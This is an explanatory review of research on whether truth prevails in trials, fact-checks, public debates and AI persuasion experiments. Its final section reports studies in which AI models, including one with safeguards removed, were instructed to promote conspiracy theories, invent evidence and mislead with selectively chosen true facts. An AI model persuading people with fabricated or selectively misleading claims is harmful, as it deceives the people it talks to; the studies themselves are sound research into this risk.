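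Errors that judge and jury share make the 87% estimate too high. Suppose false evidence, such as a mistaken eyewitness account, leads both to the wrong verdict in 10 trials out of 100. In the other 90, each is right 85% of the time, independently of the other. They agree in all 10 of the trials with false evidence and in about 67 of the rest, which again makes 77. But each is right in only 76 or 77 of the 100 trials.

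Spencer therefore treats 87% as an upper limit. He also assumes that judges are at least as accurate as juries, since they have more experience and sometimes more information. If judges were 10 points more accurate, the same agreement rate would imply that juries are right 82% of the time and judges 92%.

Much of the agreement could also arise by chance. In the later study, judges would have convicted 82% of defendants, and juries convicted 70%. If both had reached verdicts at random at those rates, they would still have agreed in 62% of trials, mostly on convictions. Putting 62% into Spencer's formula gives an accuracy of about 75%. But if 72% of the defendants were guilty, as Spencer estimates, the random judges would be right only 64% of the time and the random juries 59%. The formula overestimates accuracy here because judge and jury would often convict the same innocent people.

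### Convicting the innocent and acquitting the guilty

The agreement rate can't distinguish wrongful convictions from wrongful acquittals. To estimate them separately, Spencer sorted the trials by the judge's and jury's verdicts and also by whether each rated the evidence weak, medium or strong, which makes 36 possible combinations. He assumed that every defendant was in fact either guilty or not guilty, though the data don't record which. He then used a model to find the error rates and the share of guilty defendants that best explain how many trials fell into each combination.

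In *On Measuring the Balance between Wrongful Convictions and Wrongful Acquittals*, Spencer (2007) gives the results per 100 verdicts, using his estimate that 72 of every 100 defendants were guilty.

| Decider | Guilty and convicted | Guilty but acquitted | Innocent but convicted | Innocent and acquitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jury | 62 | 10 | 7 | 21 |
| Judge | 71 | 1 | 10 | 18 |

Judges would be right in about 88 cases and juries in 83, but the judges would convict more innocent people. Which is better depends on how much worse a wrongful conviction is than a wrongful acquittal. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. By Blackstone's standard, the juries would do better, because they would wrongly convict three fewer people and wrongly acquit only nine more.

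These estimates are rough. The estimate of 7 wrongful convictions by juries has a standard error of 2.4. In five trials, the jury rated the evidence as weak but convicted. Excluding those five trials lowers the estimated chance that a jury convicts an innocent defendant from 25% to 17%.

The hidden category may not exactly match actual guilt. If judge and jury both acquit a guilty person because the evidence is thin, the model may classify that person as innocent. The model also assumes that judge and jury err independently after accounting for guilt and the evidence ratings, so strong but misleading evidence can make both look more accurate than they are.

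The study also wasn't designed to represent American courts. The researchers chose Los Angeles and Washington partly because of concerns about hung juries there. Judge and jury agreed in 88% of trials in Los Angeles and 89% in Maricopa County, but only 66% in the Bronx and 64% in Washington. Spencer's formula would give about 94% accuracy for Los Angeles and 77% for Washington. But the places sent different cases to trial, so the gap doesn't show that Los Angeles had better juries. Spencer warns against applying his estimates even to other trials in the same four places.

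### Counting exonerations

Exonerations can reveal errors that judge and jury share. The National Registry of Exonerations has recorded more than 3,750 exonerations in the United States since 1989. By 6 April 2026 it had found 97 for 2025, according to the annual report quoted in Levy's *April 14* (2026), a post on a blog about forensic errors. That is the lowest figure in any of its annual reports since 2013. But the Registry keeps finding exonerations from earlier years, and has raised its count for 2024 from 147 to 158.

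Yearly changes in the number of exonerations are a poor measure of how often courts make mistakes. In 2022, for example, there were 105 exonerations for drug crimes, 99 of them in Cook County, Illinois. The large Cook County total came from a scandal in which Chicago police sergeant Ronald Watts and his fellow officers planted drugs and weapons on people. Those convictions entered the count when someone uncovered the misconduct, rather than when the courts made the errors.

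To estimate how often convictions are wrong, researchers need a group of convictions that someone has searched hard for errors. Gross and colleagues chose death sentences because lawyers and courts examine them unusually closely. Of the 7,482 people sentenced to death in the United States from 1973 to 2004, 117, or 1.6%, had been exonerated by the end of that period. But many had been resentenced to life in prison, after which the search for errors largely stopped.

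Their correction used survival analysis, a method for following people who leave a study at different times. Suppose courts sentence 1,000 people to death and exonerate 10 of them in the first decade. The courts then resentence 590 to life, and nobody looks at those cases again. In the second decade, the courts exonerate 8 of the 400 who remain on death row, or 2%. A simple count gives 18 exonerations among the original 1,000, or 1.8%. If the other 590 had stayed on death row and been exonerated at the same 2% rate, there would have been about 12 more exonerations, bringing the total to 3%.

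Gross and colleagues estimated that at least 4.1% of people sentenced to death would be exonerated if they all remained under that sentence, with a 95% interval of 2.8% to 5.2%. They consider this a conservative estimate of the share who were innocent, because some innocent people would never be exonerated even then. But courts sentence very few defendants to death, and the rate may be different for other crimes.

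### Stored DNA and prisoners' own accounts

Researchers can avoid relying on exonerations by testing evidence from old convictions, whether or not anyone has questioned them. Virginia's crime laboratory had kept biological samples from cases that predated DNA testing. In 2012, John Roman and colleagues at the Urban Institute, an American research organisation, reported the results of the state's tests on samples from sexual assault and murder convictions between 1973 and 1987.

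In 5% of the convictions, the DNA came from someone else and the result supported exoneration. For sexual assault alone, the figure was 8% if convictions with inconclusive tests are included and 15% if they are left out. Kelly Walsh and colleagues reexamined the Virginia cases in 2017 with more information and estimated a wrongful conviction rate of 11.6% for sexual assault.

These rates are higher than the one for death sentences, but they come from cases tried before courts could use DNA to check an eyewitness's identification. They also cover only cases with surviving biological evidence. Many crimes leave none, and in others DNA can't settle the dispute. If a defendant admits having sex but says it was consensual, for example, a match doesn't show whether he is guilty.

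Another approach is to ask prisoners. In a 2019 study, Charles Loeffler, Jordan Hyatt and Greg Ridgeway surveyed nearly 3,000 state prisoners in Pennsylvania about whether they had committed the crimes they were imprisoned for. They estimated that about 6% of convictions leading to prison were wrongful. The rate ranged from 2% for drunk driving to 40% for rape.

The survey includes ordinary crimes and people who pleaded guilty, which the other methods largely miss. But guilty prisoners may deny their crimes even in a confidential survey, and may be especially likely to deny a rape. The 40% figure is several times the rate from Virginia's DNA tests, although the two studies covered different decades and kinds of cases.

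### Guilty pleas and wrongful acquittals

Most American felony convictions come from guilty pleas, so neither side has to prove its case at trial. Comparing judges' verdicts with juries' can't reveal errors in those cases, but exonerations sometimes do. In Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, officials discovered that scores of people had pleaded guilty to drug possession before the laboratory found that the substances weren't illegal drugs. The county had cleared nearly 140 defendants by 2016.

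Those mistakes show that the possibility of a trial doesn't protect every innocent defendant. A defendant may plead guilty to avoid the risk of a longer sentence, even while the decisive test is still under way. Because no trial took place, the mistakes aren't evidence that truth loses in an adversarial trial.

Wrongful acquittals are even harder to count. An American court generally can't try someone again for the same crime after an acquittal, so lawyers have little reason to reopen the case. Spencer's study is the only one described here that estimates how often juries acquit the guilty.

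Even with a precise rate of wrongful conviction, we can't tell much about the accuracy of trials unless we also know how many acquitted defendants are guilty. Suppose juries convict 70 of 100 defendants, and 4% of those convictions, or about 3, are wrong. The juries are right in about 97 trials if all 30 acquitted defendants are innocent, but in only about 67 if all 30 are guilty.

### Who reaches trial

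Cases that go to trial are not a random sample of accusations, because prosecutors have usually dropped many of their weakest cases and defendants facing strong evidence have often pleaded guilty. Local juries also influence these choices. Eisenberg and colleagues point out that if Bronx juries have a reputation for acquitting, both sides will take it into account when deciding whether to make a deal.

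If 72% of defendants at trial are guilty, a court that convicted everyone without hearing evidence would be right 72% of the time. The next table assumes, as in Spencer's model, that juries convict 86% of guilty defendants and 25% of innocent ones, and varies only the share of defendants who are guilty.

| Guilty defendants out of 100 | Right if the court convicts everyone | Right with these juries | Difference |
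|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 82 | +22 |
| 72 | 72 | 83 | +11 |
| 90 | 90 | 85 | −5 |

The juries' accuracy hardly changes, but their advantage over convicting everyone disappears as the share of guilty defendants rises. In the last row, they make more errors in total than a court that convicts everyone. They would still be worth having because they would acquit seven or eight of the ten innocent defendants.

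Even the 11-point advantage in the middle row doesn't measure what argument adds. The juries heard witnesses and saw physical evidence besides listening to lawyers, and they might have done as well if a neutral official had presented the same material. Nobody asked the judges for a verdict before the closing arguments, so the study can't show whether those arguments changed any judge's mind.

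## Fact-checks, corrections and the backfire effect

When a journalist fact-checks a politician's false claim, usually nobody replies to the journalist before the reader makes up her mind. In court, the other side could attack the correction, so the truth should win more easily in a fact-check than in a trial. But for years many people worried about a *backfire effect*, in which a correction strengthens the false belief it challenges.

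Most experiments on corrections compare people who read only a false claim with people who also read a correction. This shows what people gain from hearing both sides instead of only the false one. It doesn't measure the advantage a correction gets from being true, because researchers rarely test false "corrections" of true claims. A fact-check may succeed partly because it is true and partly because people read it last.

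### Corrections that seemed to backfire

The worry came largely from Nyhan and Reifler's *When Corrections Fail* (2010). They gave mock news articles to students at a Catholic university in the American Midwest. In a 2005 experiment, 130 students read about a speech in which President Bush warned that Saddam Hussein might have passed weapons to terrorists. Some versions of the article added that an official report had found no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. The students then said how far they agreed that Iraq had possessed such weapons and had hidden or destroyed them just before the American invasion. A 2006 experiment did the same with the claim that Bush's tax cuts had increased government revenue.

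| False claim | Readers | Agreed without a correction | Agreed after a correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq had the weapons | 33 conservatives | 32% | 64% |
| Iraq had the weapons | 97 others | 22% | 13% |
| Tax cuts raised revenue | 60 conservatives | 36% | 67% |
| Tax cuts raised revenue | 136 others | 31% | 28% |

Nyhan and Reifler suggested that people who read an unwelcome correction think up arguments against it, and may end up with more reasons for their original view than they had before. They doubted that distrust of the media was the whole explanation, since a reader who distrusts a newspaper can ignore it. In the 2006 experiments, it made no significant difference whether the article was attributed to the *New York Times* or Fox News.

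Their other results were less alarming. When they repeated the Iraq experiment in 2006 with simpler wording, the correction made conservatives *less* likely to believe in the weapons. It failed only among conservatives who considered Iraq the country's most important problem, a group of just eight people. They also corrected a claim that appealed to liberals, that Bush had banned stem cell research, when he had only limited federal funding for it. Liberals' beliefs did not change significantly.

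The samples were also small. If a handful of the 33 conservatives had answered differently, the first backfire effect would have disappeared. According to the correction about taxes, revenue had fallen after the 2001 tax cuts, but a supporter of the cuts could make the obvious reply that it would have fallen further without them.

### The search for more cases

In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter (2016) ran five experiments with more than 10,100 people and corrected claims on 52 issues. They chose polarized issues on which backfire seemed most likely, but none of the corrections backfired. They told the journalism institute Poynter (2016) that people were especially happy to accept a correction that embarrassed the other party. Even so, people of all political views generally moved at least partway toward the facts.

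Other researchers had proposed that corrections backfire because they repeat the falsehood. A headline saying that apricot seeds do *not* cure cancer also makes the link between apricot seeds and curing cancer more familiar, and people tend to believe familiar claims. *Searching for the Backfire Effect* (Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer, 2020) traces this idea to an unpublished study of a flyer about myths and facts on flu vaccination. Other researchers failed to replicate the study's result. A meta-analysis of 10 studies found no significant difference between corrections that repeated the false claim and those that didn't.

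*Correcting vaccine misinformation* (2023) repeated an earlier experiment in which a list of vaccine myths and facts had seemed to backfire. The researchers added a list that labelled the myths as myths without giving any facts, because such a weak correction should be especially likely to backfire. They failed to replicate the effect.

Corrections may still backfire in some cases. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* (2023) tested corrections that people read without first reading the false claim. When people had reason to be sceptical of the correction, they relied more on the false claim in their written answers. One participant was told that a sports arena had not caused a government deficit and concluded that "it is probably due to the sports arena". But the same experiment found no sign of backfire on rating scales.

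### How unreliable questions produce backfire

A survey question is reliable if people who answer it twice give similar answers when nothing has changed in between. Unreliable questions can make a helpful correction look harmful.

Suppose everyone's settled belief in a claim is 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, but the question is so vague that each person is equally likely to answer 3, 5 or 7. A correction then lowers everyone's belief by one point, so the second answers are equally likely to be 2, 4 or 6. One person in nine will answer 3 the first time and 6 the second, and will seem to have reacted badly to a correction that helped everybody. The people who first answered 3 will average 4 the second time, so a researcher who studied only people with low initial belief would conclude that the correction had backfired.

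This is regression to the mean, and a control group reveals it. Even without a correction, one person in three would have given a second answer at least two points higher, and those who first answered 3 would have averaged 5 the second time.

Regression to the mean can't explain Nyhan and Reifler's results, because they asked each person only once and compared corrected readers with uncorrected ones. But unreliable answers also produce large chance differences between small groups, and researchers who examine many subgroups are more likely to find such a difference. In their 2020 review, Swire-Thompson and colleagues note that backfire effects had appeared almost exclusively in political or attitudinal subgroups, which varied from study to study. Backfire appeared in 37% of the measures that used a single question and only 8% of those that used several.

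Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022), in *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*, then tested the explanation directly. In two experiments with 920 people in all, participants rated 21 false claims, such as that the British spread Marmite is made mainly from meat. Some read a short correction of each claim, and everyone rated the claims again three weeks later. In the first experiment, an average of 13% of corrected participants raised their belief in a claim by two points or more, compared with 24% of participants who had read no corrections.

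Belief in a claim never rose significantly more often after a correction than it did in the control group. The claims that seemed to backfire most were those with the least reliable answers, and reliability explained 37% of the variation in backfire between claims in one experiment and 53% in the other. Claims that people considered important were no more likely to backfire, contrary to the theory that corrections backfire because people defend their worldview.

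A question can be unreliable because it is badly worded or because people have no settled opinion to report, and the experiments don't separate the two. The participants were also ordinary online survey-takers, so the results don't rule out backfire among committed believers in a conspiracy theory.

Researchers still sometimes treat individual moves away from the truth as harm caused by a fact-check. *Does fact-checking COVID-19 fake news on social media correct readers' false beliefs?* (2026), a study of young people in China, found that after a fact-check of one story, 41.4% of participants moved toward the truth and 14.1% moved away from it. The study describes the second group as negatively affected by the fact-check, but some of them may have changed their answers without it. The control group's answers didn't change significantly overall, though similar numbers of people could have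 moved in each direction.

### How much corrections help

Corrections usually make beliefs more accurate, but estimates of how much vary widely. *Fact-Checking* (Walter, Cohen and colleagues, 2020) combined 30 studies of political fact-checks, with 20,963 participants in total, and found an average improvement in accuracy of 0.29 standard deviations. If beliefs follow bell curves, a randomly chosen person who has read a fact-check has about a 58% chance of holding a more accurate belief than a randomly chosen person who hasn't.

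In *The global effectiveness of fact-checking*, Porter and Wood (2021) ran simultaneous experiments in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Fact-checks reduced false beliefs in every country, by an average of at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale, and the effects varied surprisingly little between countries.

Science seemed to be an exception. In a 2023 meta-analysis, Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín concluded that attempts to debunk false claims about science were, on average, unsuccessful. After they fixed some coding mistakes, the average effect was 0.11 standard deviations and not statistically significant, but that average combined two different measurements.

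Some experiments on corrections, such as *Correcting COVID-19 vaccine misinformation in 10 countries*, have three groups. One group reads nothing, another reads a false claim, and a third reads the false claim and a correction. Suppose their average belief in the claim is 30, 60 and 45 on a scale from 0 to 100. Belief in the corrected group is 15 points lower than in the group that read only the false claim, but 15 points higher than in the group that read nothing. Chan and Albarracín counted the first kind of difference as positive and the second as negative, then averaged them. In this example, the average would be zero, even though the correction undid half of the false claim's effect on belief.

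Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, compares this to a dieter who wants to lose 10 pounds and loses 5. Averaging the 5 pounds lost with the 5 not lost would suggest that the diet had no effect. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, make the same criticism and estimate that 35% of the papers citing the meta-analysis used it as evidence that such corrections have little or no effect.

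In *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025), Chan and Albarracín explain that only 28% of the experiments had made both comparisons, so pooling let them use more of the research. They also found signs of opposite publication biases. Research on corrections seemed to be missing studies in which the correction failed, while research on persistent false beliefs seemed to be missing studies in which little of the belief persisted. These biases could offset each other in the pooled data, but only if they are about equally strong. The pooled figure also still measures something different, namely whether corrections remove more of a falsehood's influence than they leave behind.

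The two sides disagree less about the effect of the corrections themselves. Chan and Albarracín find an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations (95% interval 0.28 to 0.50) when people who read a correction are compared with people who read only the false claim. They call this effect significant but small, and say they never suggested that corrections had no effect.

An earlier meta-analysis by Chan and colleagues (2017) found much larger effects, from 1.14 to 1.33. Prior beliefs are probably part of the reason for the difference. If researchers invent a story and retract part of it minutes later, readers have no other reason to believe the retracted part, but claims about vaccines or tax cuts may fit with what people have believed for years. Walter and colleagues found that existing beliefs, ideology and knowledge greatly weaken the effect of political fact-checks. Fact-checks also worked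 less well when they refuted only part of a claim or used a "truth scale", a graphic that rates how true a statement is.

Corrections have a smaller effect on more entrenched beliefs too. Dolan (2026) reports in *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work best* that a meta-analysis of efforts to reduce belief in conspiracy theories, covering about 28,000 people, found modest reductions, particularly from fact-checks and alternative explanations.

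### Reasoning from a claim after its retraction

People can accept a correction and still use the false claim in their reasoning, which psychologists call the *continued influence effect*. In experiments by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert (1994), people read messages about a warehouse fire. They were first told that a closet held cans of oil paint and gas cylinders, and later that it had been empty. Many readers who remembered the correction still blamed the paint or gas when they explained details such as why there was so much smoke. They did so less when the correction came with another cause, such as arson.

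The story model of jury decisions may explain why. The paint explains the smoke, so removing it from the story leaves the smoke unexplained, and readers may prefer a discredited explanation to none. A lawyer who shows that a witness was wrong about who committed a crime may therefore do better if she can also suggest who did.

*A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants. After a correction, the average correlation between having heard the misinformation and people's later beliefs or reasoning was 0.05 in size, or about a tenth of a standard deviation. Simmons put the persistence in the science studies much higher, at 0.39, so the influence that remains after a correction seems to vary a great deal.

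Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections worked better when they were coherent, fitted the audience's worldview and came from whoever had made the false claim. Corrections worked less well when the original source was credible, people had heard the claim several times or the correction came late. All three of these conditions are common in trials. A respected expert may testify on Monday, a lawyer may repeat the testimony all week, and the other side may not be able to answer until the week after.

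Judges may also tell jurors to disregard inadmissible evidence they have already heard. Nancy Steblay and colleagues (2006) combined 48 studies of such instructions, with more than 8,000 participants. The excluded evidence still influenced verdicts, although jurors were more likely to comply when the judge explained why it was inadmissible.

Whether jurors disregard excluded evidence depends on why it was excluded. In an experiment by Saul Kassin and Samuel Sommers (1997), mock jurors learned of a recorded confession that the judge then excluded. Those told that the recording was barely audible mostly ignored it, while those told that the police had obtained it illegally were more likely to convict. The second group weren't necessarily reasoning badly, because an illegal recording can still show that the defendant is guilty. An instruction to disregard evidence is like a fact-check only when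 the evidence is unreliable. In other cases, the judge is asking jurors to put a rule ahead of what they believe to be true.

### Corrections fade

Porter and Wood found that most of the effects they measured were still detectable more than two weeks later. But *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (2026), which reports two experiments with 6,983 people, found that the effects of fact-checks had largely faded within two weeks.

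These results may be compatible. If a fact-check lowers belief by 10 points on the day and by 3 points two weeks later, most of the effect has gone, but a large enough experiment can still detect the rest. How closely people read the correction may also matter. In Swire-Thompson and colleagues' 2022 experiments, corrected participants believed the false claims 1.2 standard deviations less after three weeks than other participants had at the start. The corrected participants had read a two- or three-sentence explanation for each claim and then rated how surprising it was, which probably made them pay more attention than most people pay to a fact-check online.

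In the second experiment in *Time is the fire in which message effects burn*, simple reminders of the corrections made their effects last significantly longer. In a trial, a correction usually needs to last only until the jurors reach a verdict, and a closing argument can remind them of it. But a voter may read a fact-check months before an election.

### Beliefs change more easily than votes

A person can accept a correction but still hold the opinion that the false claim supported. During the 2016 American presidential campaign, Brendan Nyhan, Ethan Porter, Jason Reifler and Thomas Wood tested fact-checks of claims Donald Trump made in his convention speech and in a debate. The fact-checks made beliefs more accurate, even among his supporters, but had no measurable effect on how people felt about him.

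This isn't surprising, because people have many reasons for supporting a candidate. Someone who learns that crime has fallen, not risen, may still prefer Trump's policies on taxes or immigration.

Facts have sometimes changed opinions about policy. In research that Nyhan and Reifler reviewed in 2010, James Kuklinski and colleagues found that giving people in Illinois a set of facts about welfare had no effect on their opinions. In a later experiment, they asked students how much of the national budget went to welfare and how much should, then immediately told them the true figure, and the students' opinions did change. Other studies found that facts about crime, foreign aid and schools changed people's views on policy, but that correcting exaggerated beliefs about the number of immigrants had little effect on attitudes toward immigration.

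The gap between facts and opinions matters less for a judge or juror deciding a question of fact. If a juror stops believing that the defendant's car was near the warehouse, she should become less confident that he is guilty. But if she dislikes him, she may find another reason to convict, just as a voter may find another reason to support a candidate.

### Doubt about true news

Like an opposing expert, a fact-check might make people better at telling truth from falsehood, or just more sceptical of everything. Emma Hoes and colleagues (2024) tested this with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Fact-checks, tips on spotting misinformation and news coverage about misinformation all reduced belief in false claims, but they also made true information seem less credible.

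People may already be too sceptical of news. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined experiments with 194,438 participants from 40 countries. Participants rated true news as much more accurate than false news, by 1.12 standard deviations. But they were better at recognising false news as false than true news as true, by 0.32 standard deviations. As with expert evidence, general scepticism is harmful when most of what people read is true, and experiments that test only false claims can't detect that harm.

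### Notes written by other users

On the social media platform X, users can write short notes that correct or add context to a post, and other users rate them. A note becomes public only if users who have usually disagreed in their past ratings agree that it is helpful, so one political camp can't easily publish notes by outvoting the other.

The system still relies on professional fact-checkers. Maldita.es' *Fact-checking works* (2024) describes an analysis of notes on X in 2024, in which articles by fact-checkers were the third most cited source. Notes that linked to them seemed more credible and were more likely to win agreement. Maldita.es is a fact-checking organisation, so it has an interest in the result. The finding is also only a correlation, which could arise because fact-checkers write about the claims that are easiest to disprove.

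The clearest field evidence concerns how far posts spread. Isaac Slaughter and colleagues (2025) studied about 40,000 posts for which users had proposed notes, and compared posts that received a public note with similar posts that didn't. Once a note appeared, reposts fell by about 46% and likes by about 44%. But over a post's whole life, reposts fell by only about 12%, because most sharing happened before the note appeared.

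The study measured sharing, not belief, so it can't show how many readers changed their minds. But it does reveal a problem that laboratory experiments miss because they show everyone the correction. Most people who see a false post may never see the note, whereas jurors must hear both sides before they decide.

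## Whether true claims persuade better than false ones

To measure directly how much truth helps an advocate persuade, an experiment needs the same advocate to argue for both true and false answers. Experiments on fact-checks rarely do this. AI models have made it much easier, since one model can argue either side of the same question. Earlier experiments on public debates didn't have the debaters switch sides, but they tested whether hearing both sides leaves an audience better off.

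### Answering a science denier in public

Broadcasters sometimes invite a scientist to debate someone who rejects well-established science, such as the safety of vaccines, and some scientists worry that taking part will make things worse. Two psychologists at the University of Erfurt tested this in six online experiments with 1,773 people. Participants read or heard an interview with a man who opposed a vaccine or, in one experiment, action on climate change. Either nobody answered him, or an advocate for science gave facts about the topic, exposed his rhetorical technique, or did both.

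For example, the denier demanded that a vaccine be 100% safe. The advocate could describe the vaccine's safety record or point out that no medical product, not even aspirin, meets that standard.

The denier did the most damage when nobody replied. Replying with the facts improved people's attitudes by 0.21 standard deviations and their intention to act, for example by getting vaccinated, by 0.33. Exposing the denier's technique improved both by 0.31. Doing both was not significantly better than doing either one alone. The replies didn't backfire, even among American conservatives and people with little confidence in vaccines, who seemed to benefit most.

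But in five of the six experiments, the debate usually left audiences less favourable to the scientific position than before, even when an advocate for science replied. Hearing both sides was better than hearing only the denier, but worse than hearing neither. A scientist should therefore take part if the debate will happen anyway, and refuse if refusing would cancel it. Many participants probably agreed with the scientists at the start, so a debate had more room to lower their support than to raise it.

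### When a debate makes a settled question look open

A debate with one speaker on each side may also mislead people about how much experts disagree, a problem that critics of journalism call *false balance*. In *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, Koehler (2016) showed about 400 Americans one of four statements about economics and the exact percentages of a panel of leading economists who agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. One statement was that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars, and 93% of the panel agreed while 2% disagreed. Some participants also read a short comment from one economist on each side.

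On the two questions where most of the panel agreed, people who read the comments perceived less agreement than those who saw only the percentages. They were also less likely to think the experts agreed enough to guide government policy. On the two questions that divided the panel, the comments made little difference.

The participants had the exact percentages and knew that the comments came from opposite sides, so they should have learned nothing from the comments about how many economists agreed. In similar experiments with film reviews, the effect was largest when people had to rate each comment. Koehler suggests that false balance may therefore have a stronger effect in ordinary news, where a quarrel may attract more attention than a percentage. But he measured what people thought the experts believed, not whether the comments made people's own opinions less accurate.

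Northwestern University (2022) reports that false balance can also lead people to doubt the scientific consensus on climate change. Another Northwestern University article reports that a statement emphasising the consensus helped because participants then gave less weight to the deniers. *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch, 2020) discusses giving each position as much weight as the evidence supports, for example by inviting more advocates of the scientific view.

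That remedy works only if somebody already knows which side the evidence supports. A court can't give three lawyers to the side that is right, since the trial is meant to find out which side that is. But it can let an expert testify about how many others in the field agree.

### The same advocate on both sides

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, came closer to measuring the truth advantage. People took a ten-question quiz while chatting with a persuader, either another person or Anthropic's AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each question had two possible answers, and the experimenters randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong one. Quiz takers earned money for right answers, and human persuaders earned money for persuading them.

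| Persuader | Quiz takers agreed when the persuader argued for the right answer | Agreed when the persuader argued for the wrong answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89% | 46% | 43 points |
| Paid humans | 85% | 35% | 50 points |

These differences look like large truth advantages, but part of each comes from what the quiz takers already knew. Suppose they would have got 71% right working alone. Claude's true arguments would then have raised their accuracy by about 18 points, to 89%, and its false ones would have lowered it by about 17, to 54%. True and false arguments would have been almost equally persuasive, despite the 43-point difference between the 89% of answers that were right after true arguments and the 46% that were wrong after false ones.

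Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) largely removed this head start in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* by choosing questions about physics, probability and similar topics that students had answered correctly only 47% of the time. They found limited evidence that AI models were more persuasive when arguing for the truth, and the advantage appeared only when participants were already very confident in their answers.

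Participants learned to distrust an unreliable model only if they saw the right answer after each conversation. With that feedback, they trusted the model 67% of the time if it had always been right and 21% of the time if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, they trusted the always-right model 38% of the time and the always-wrong model 48% of the time, and Jones and colleagues conclude that the two were equally persuasive. Jurors are like the participants who got no feedback, because nobody tells them during a trial which witnesses have been right so far.

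### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that conversations with an AI model reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20%, and that the effect lasted at least two months. This could mean that good evidence changes minds when someone presents it well, or that AI models can persuade people of almost anything.

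To distinguish between these explanations, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had AI models argue both for and against conspiracy theories (*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, 2026). In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a theory they were unsure about, which meant rating their belief in it between 25 and 75 on a scale from 0 to 100. They then chatted with a model, typically for five to ten minutes, and rated their belief again. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

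The table shows the average change in belief. Except where noted, the researchers allowed the models to invent evidence.

| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, using only true statements | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
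| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

When GPT-4o was free to lie, it was about as persuasive arguing for conspiracy theories as against them. The newer models differed in which side they argued more persuasively, and the truth had no consistent advantage. In the first two experiments, participants also rated the arguments for the theories as stronger and more informative than the arguments against them.

In the first experiment, large shifts in belief were more common when the model argued for the truth, a difference the averages don't show. Of the people who heard the case against a theory, 16% moved at least 40 points toward the model's side, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. This might matter little in court, however, because a juror who starts near 50% and has to choose a side may need only a small shift to decide.

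False beliefs were also easy to reverse. After the model argued for a conspiracy theory in the first experiment, a second AI conversation rebutted its false claims, and belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below its level before the experiment. But the researchers had also warned participants that the first model might have used false information. In a trial, the opposing lawyer can make that accusation, but the jury has to decide whether to believe it.

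The truth had a clearer advantage in what people were willing to say in public. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote mock social media posts before and after the conversation. The share who would post in favour of the theory fell by 24 percentage points when the model had argued against it. That share rose by less than 9 points when Claude or Grok had argued for it, and neither increase was statistically significant. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more cautious about sharing something that might be false than about believing it.

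### Misleading people with true statements

Telling GPT-4o to use only true statements made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories but hardly affected its ability to argue against them. One reason is that in about 15% of conversations it didn't really argue for the theory, and often argued against it instead. Belief fell by 14 points on average in those conversations. When the model did promote the theory as instructed, it was still only 64% as persuasive as the standard version, which could lie.

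The model still raised belief, even though only 6% of its supporting claims were clearly false. A person can mislead others by choosing which true facts to mention. For example, someone who thinks the moon landings were faked can truthfully say that NASA erased its original tapes of the first moonwalk, without adding that television companies kept recordings of the broadcast.

Banning false statements made the model much less able to mislead people, but they would still have needed an opponent, like the one in Milgrom and Roberts's analysis, to supply the facts the model left out.

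OpenAI's GPT-5.2 behaved differently from the other models in the fourth experiment. When researchers told it to promote a conspiracy theory and allowed it to lie, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and refused in another 15.6%. Belief in the theories fell by 14 points on average. Truth did better here because the advocate usually declined to argue for a falsehood, not because listeners were better at resisting one. An adversarial procedure loses this protection when it assigns someone to argue the false side.

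### Political opinions and the facts behind them

Much of the research on AI persuasion concerns political opinions, which often depend on values as well as facts. Whether to raise the minimum wage, for example, depends partly on how many jobs it would eliminate and partly on how to weigh the losses of people who would lose their jobs against the gains of those who would earn more. Changing someone's mind about such a policy doesn't in itself move them toward or away from the truth. But an advocate's factual claims can be true or false, so researchers can still ask whether false ones persuade better.

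Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 AI models discuss 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people in Britain. They used AI, checked against professional fact-checkers, to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made, and 81% were accurate.

The models were most persuasive when instructed to concentrate on facts and evidence. This instruction worked better than instructions to tell stories or appeal to the listener's moral values, and it made the models 27% more persuasive than simply instructing them to be as persuasive as they could. But it also made some of the most persuasive models less accurate. With this instruction, 62% of one GPT-4o version's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

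The false claims may not be what persuaded people, because that version of GPT-4o also made more true claims when told to use facts. It made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation with that instruction, and fewer than 10 without it. At 25 claims, about 16 would be accurate and 9 or 10 inaccurate, compared with about 8 accurate and 2 inaccurate at 10 claims.

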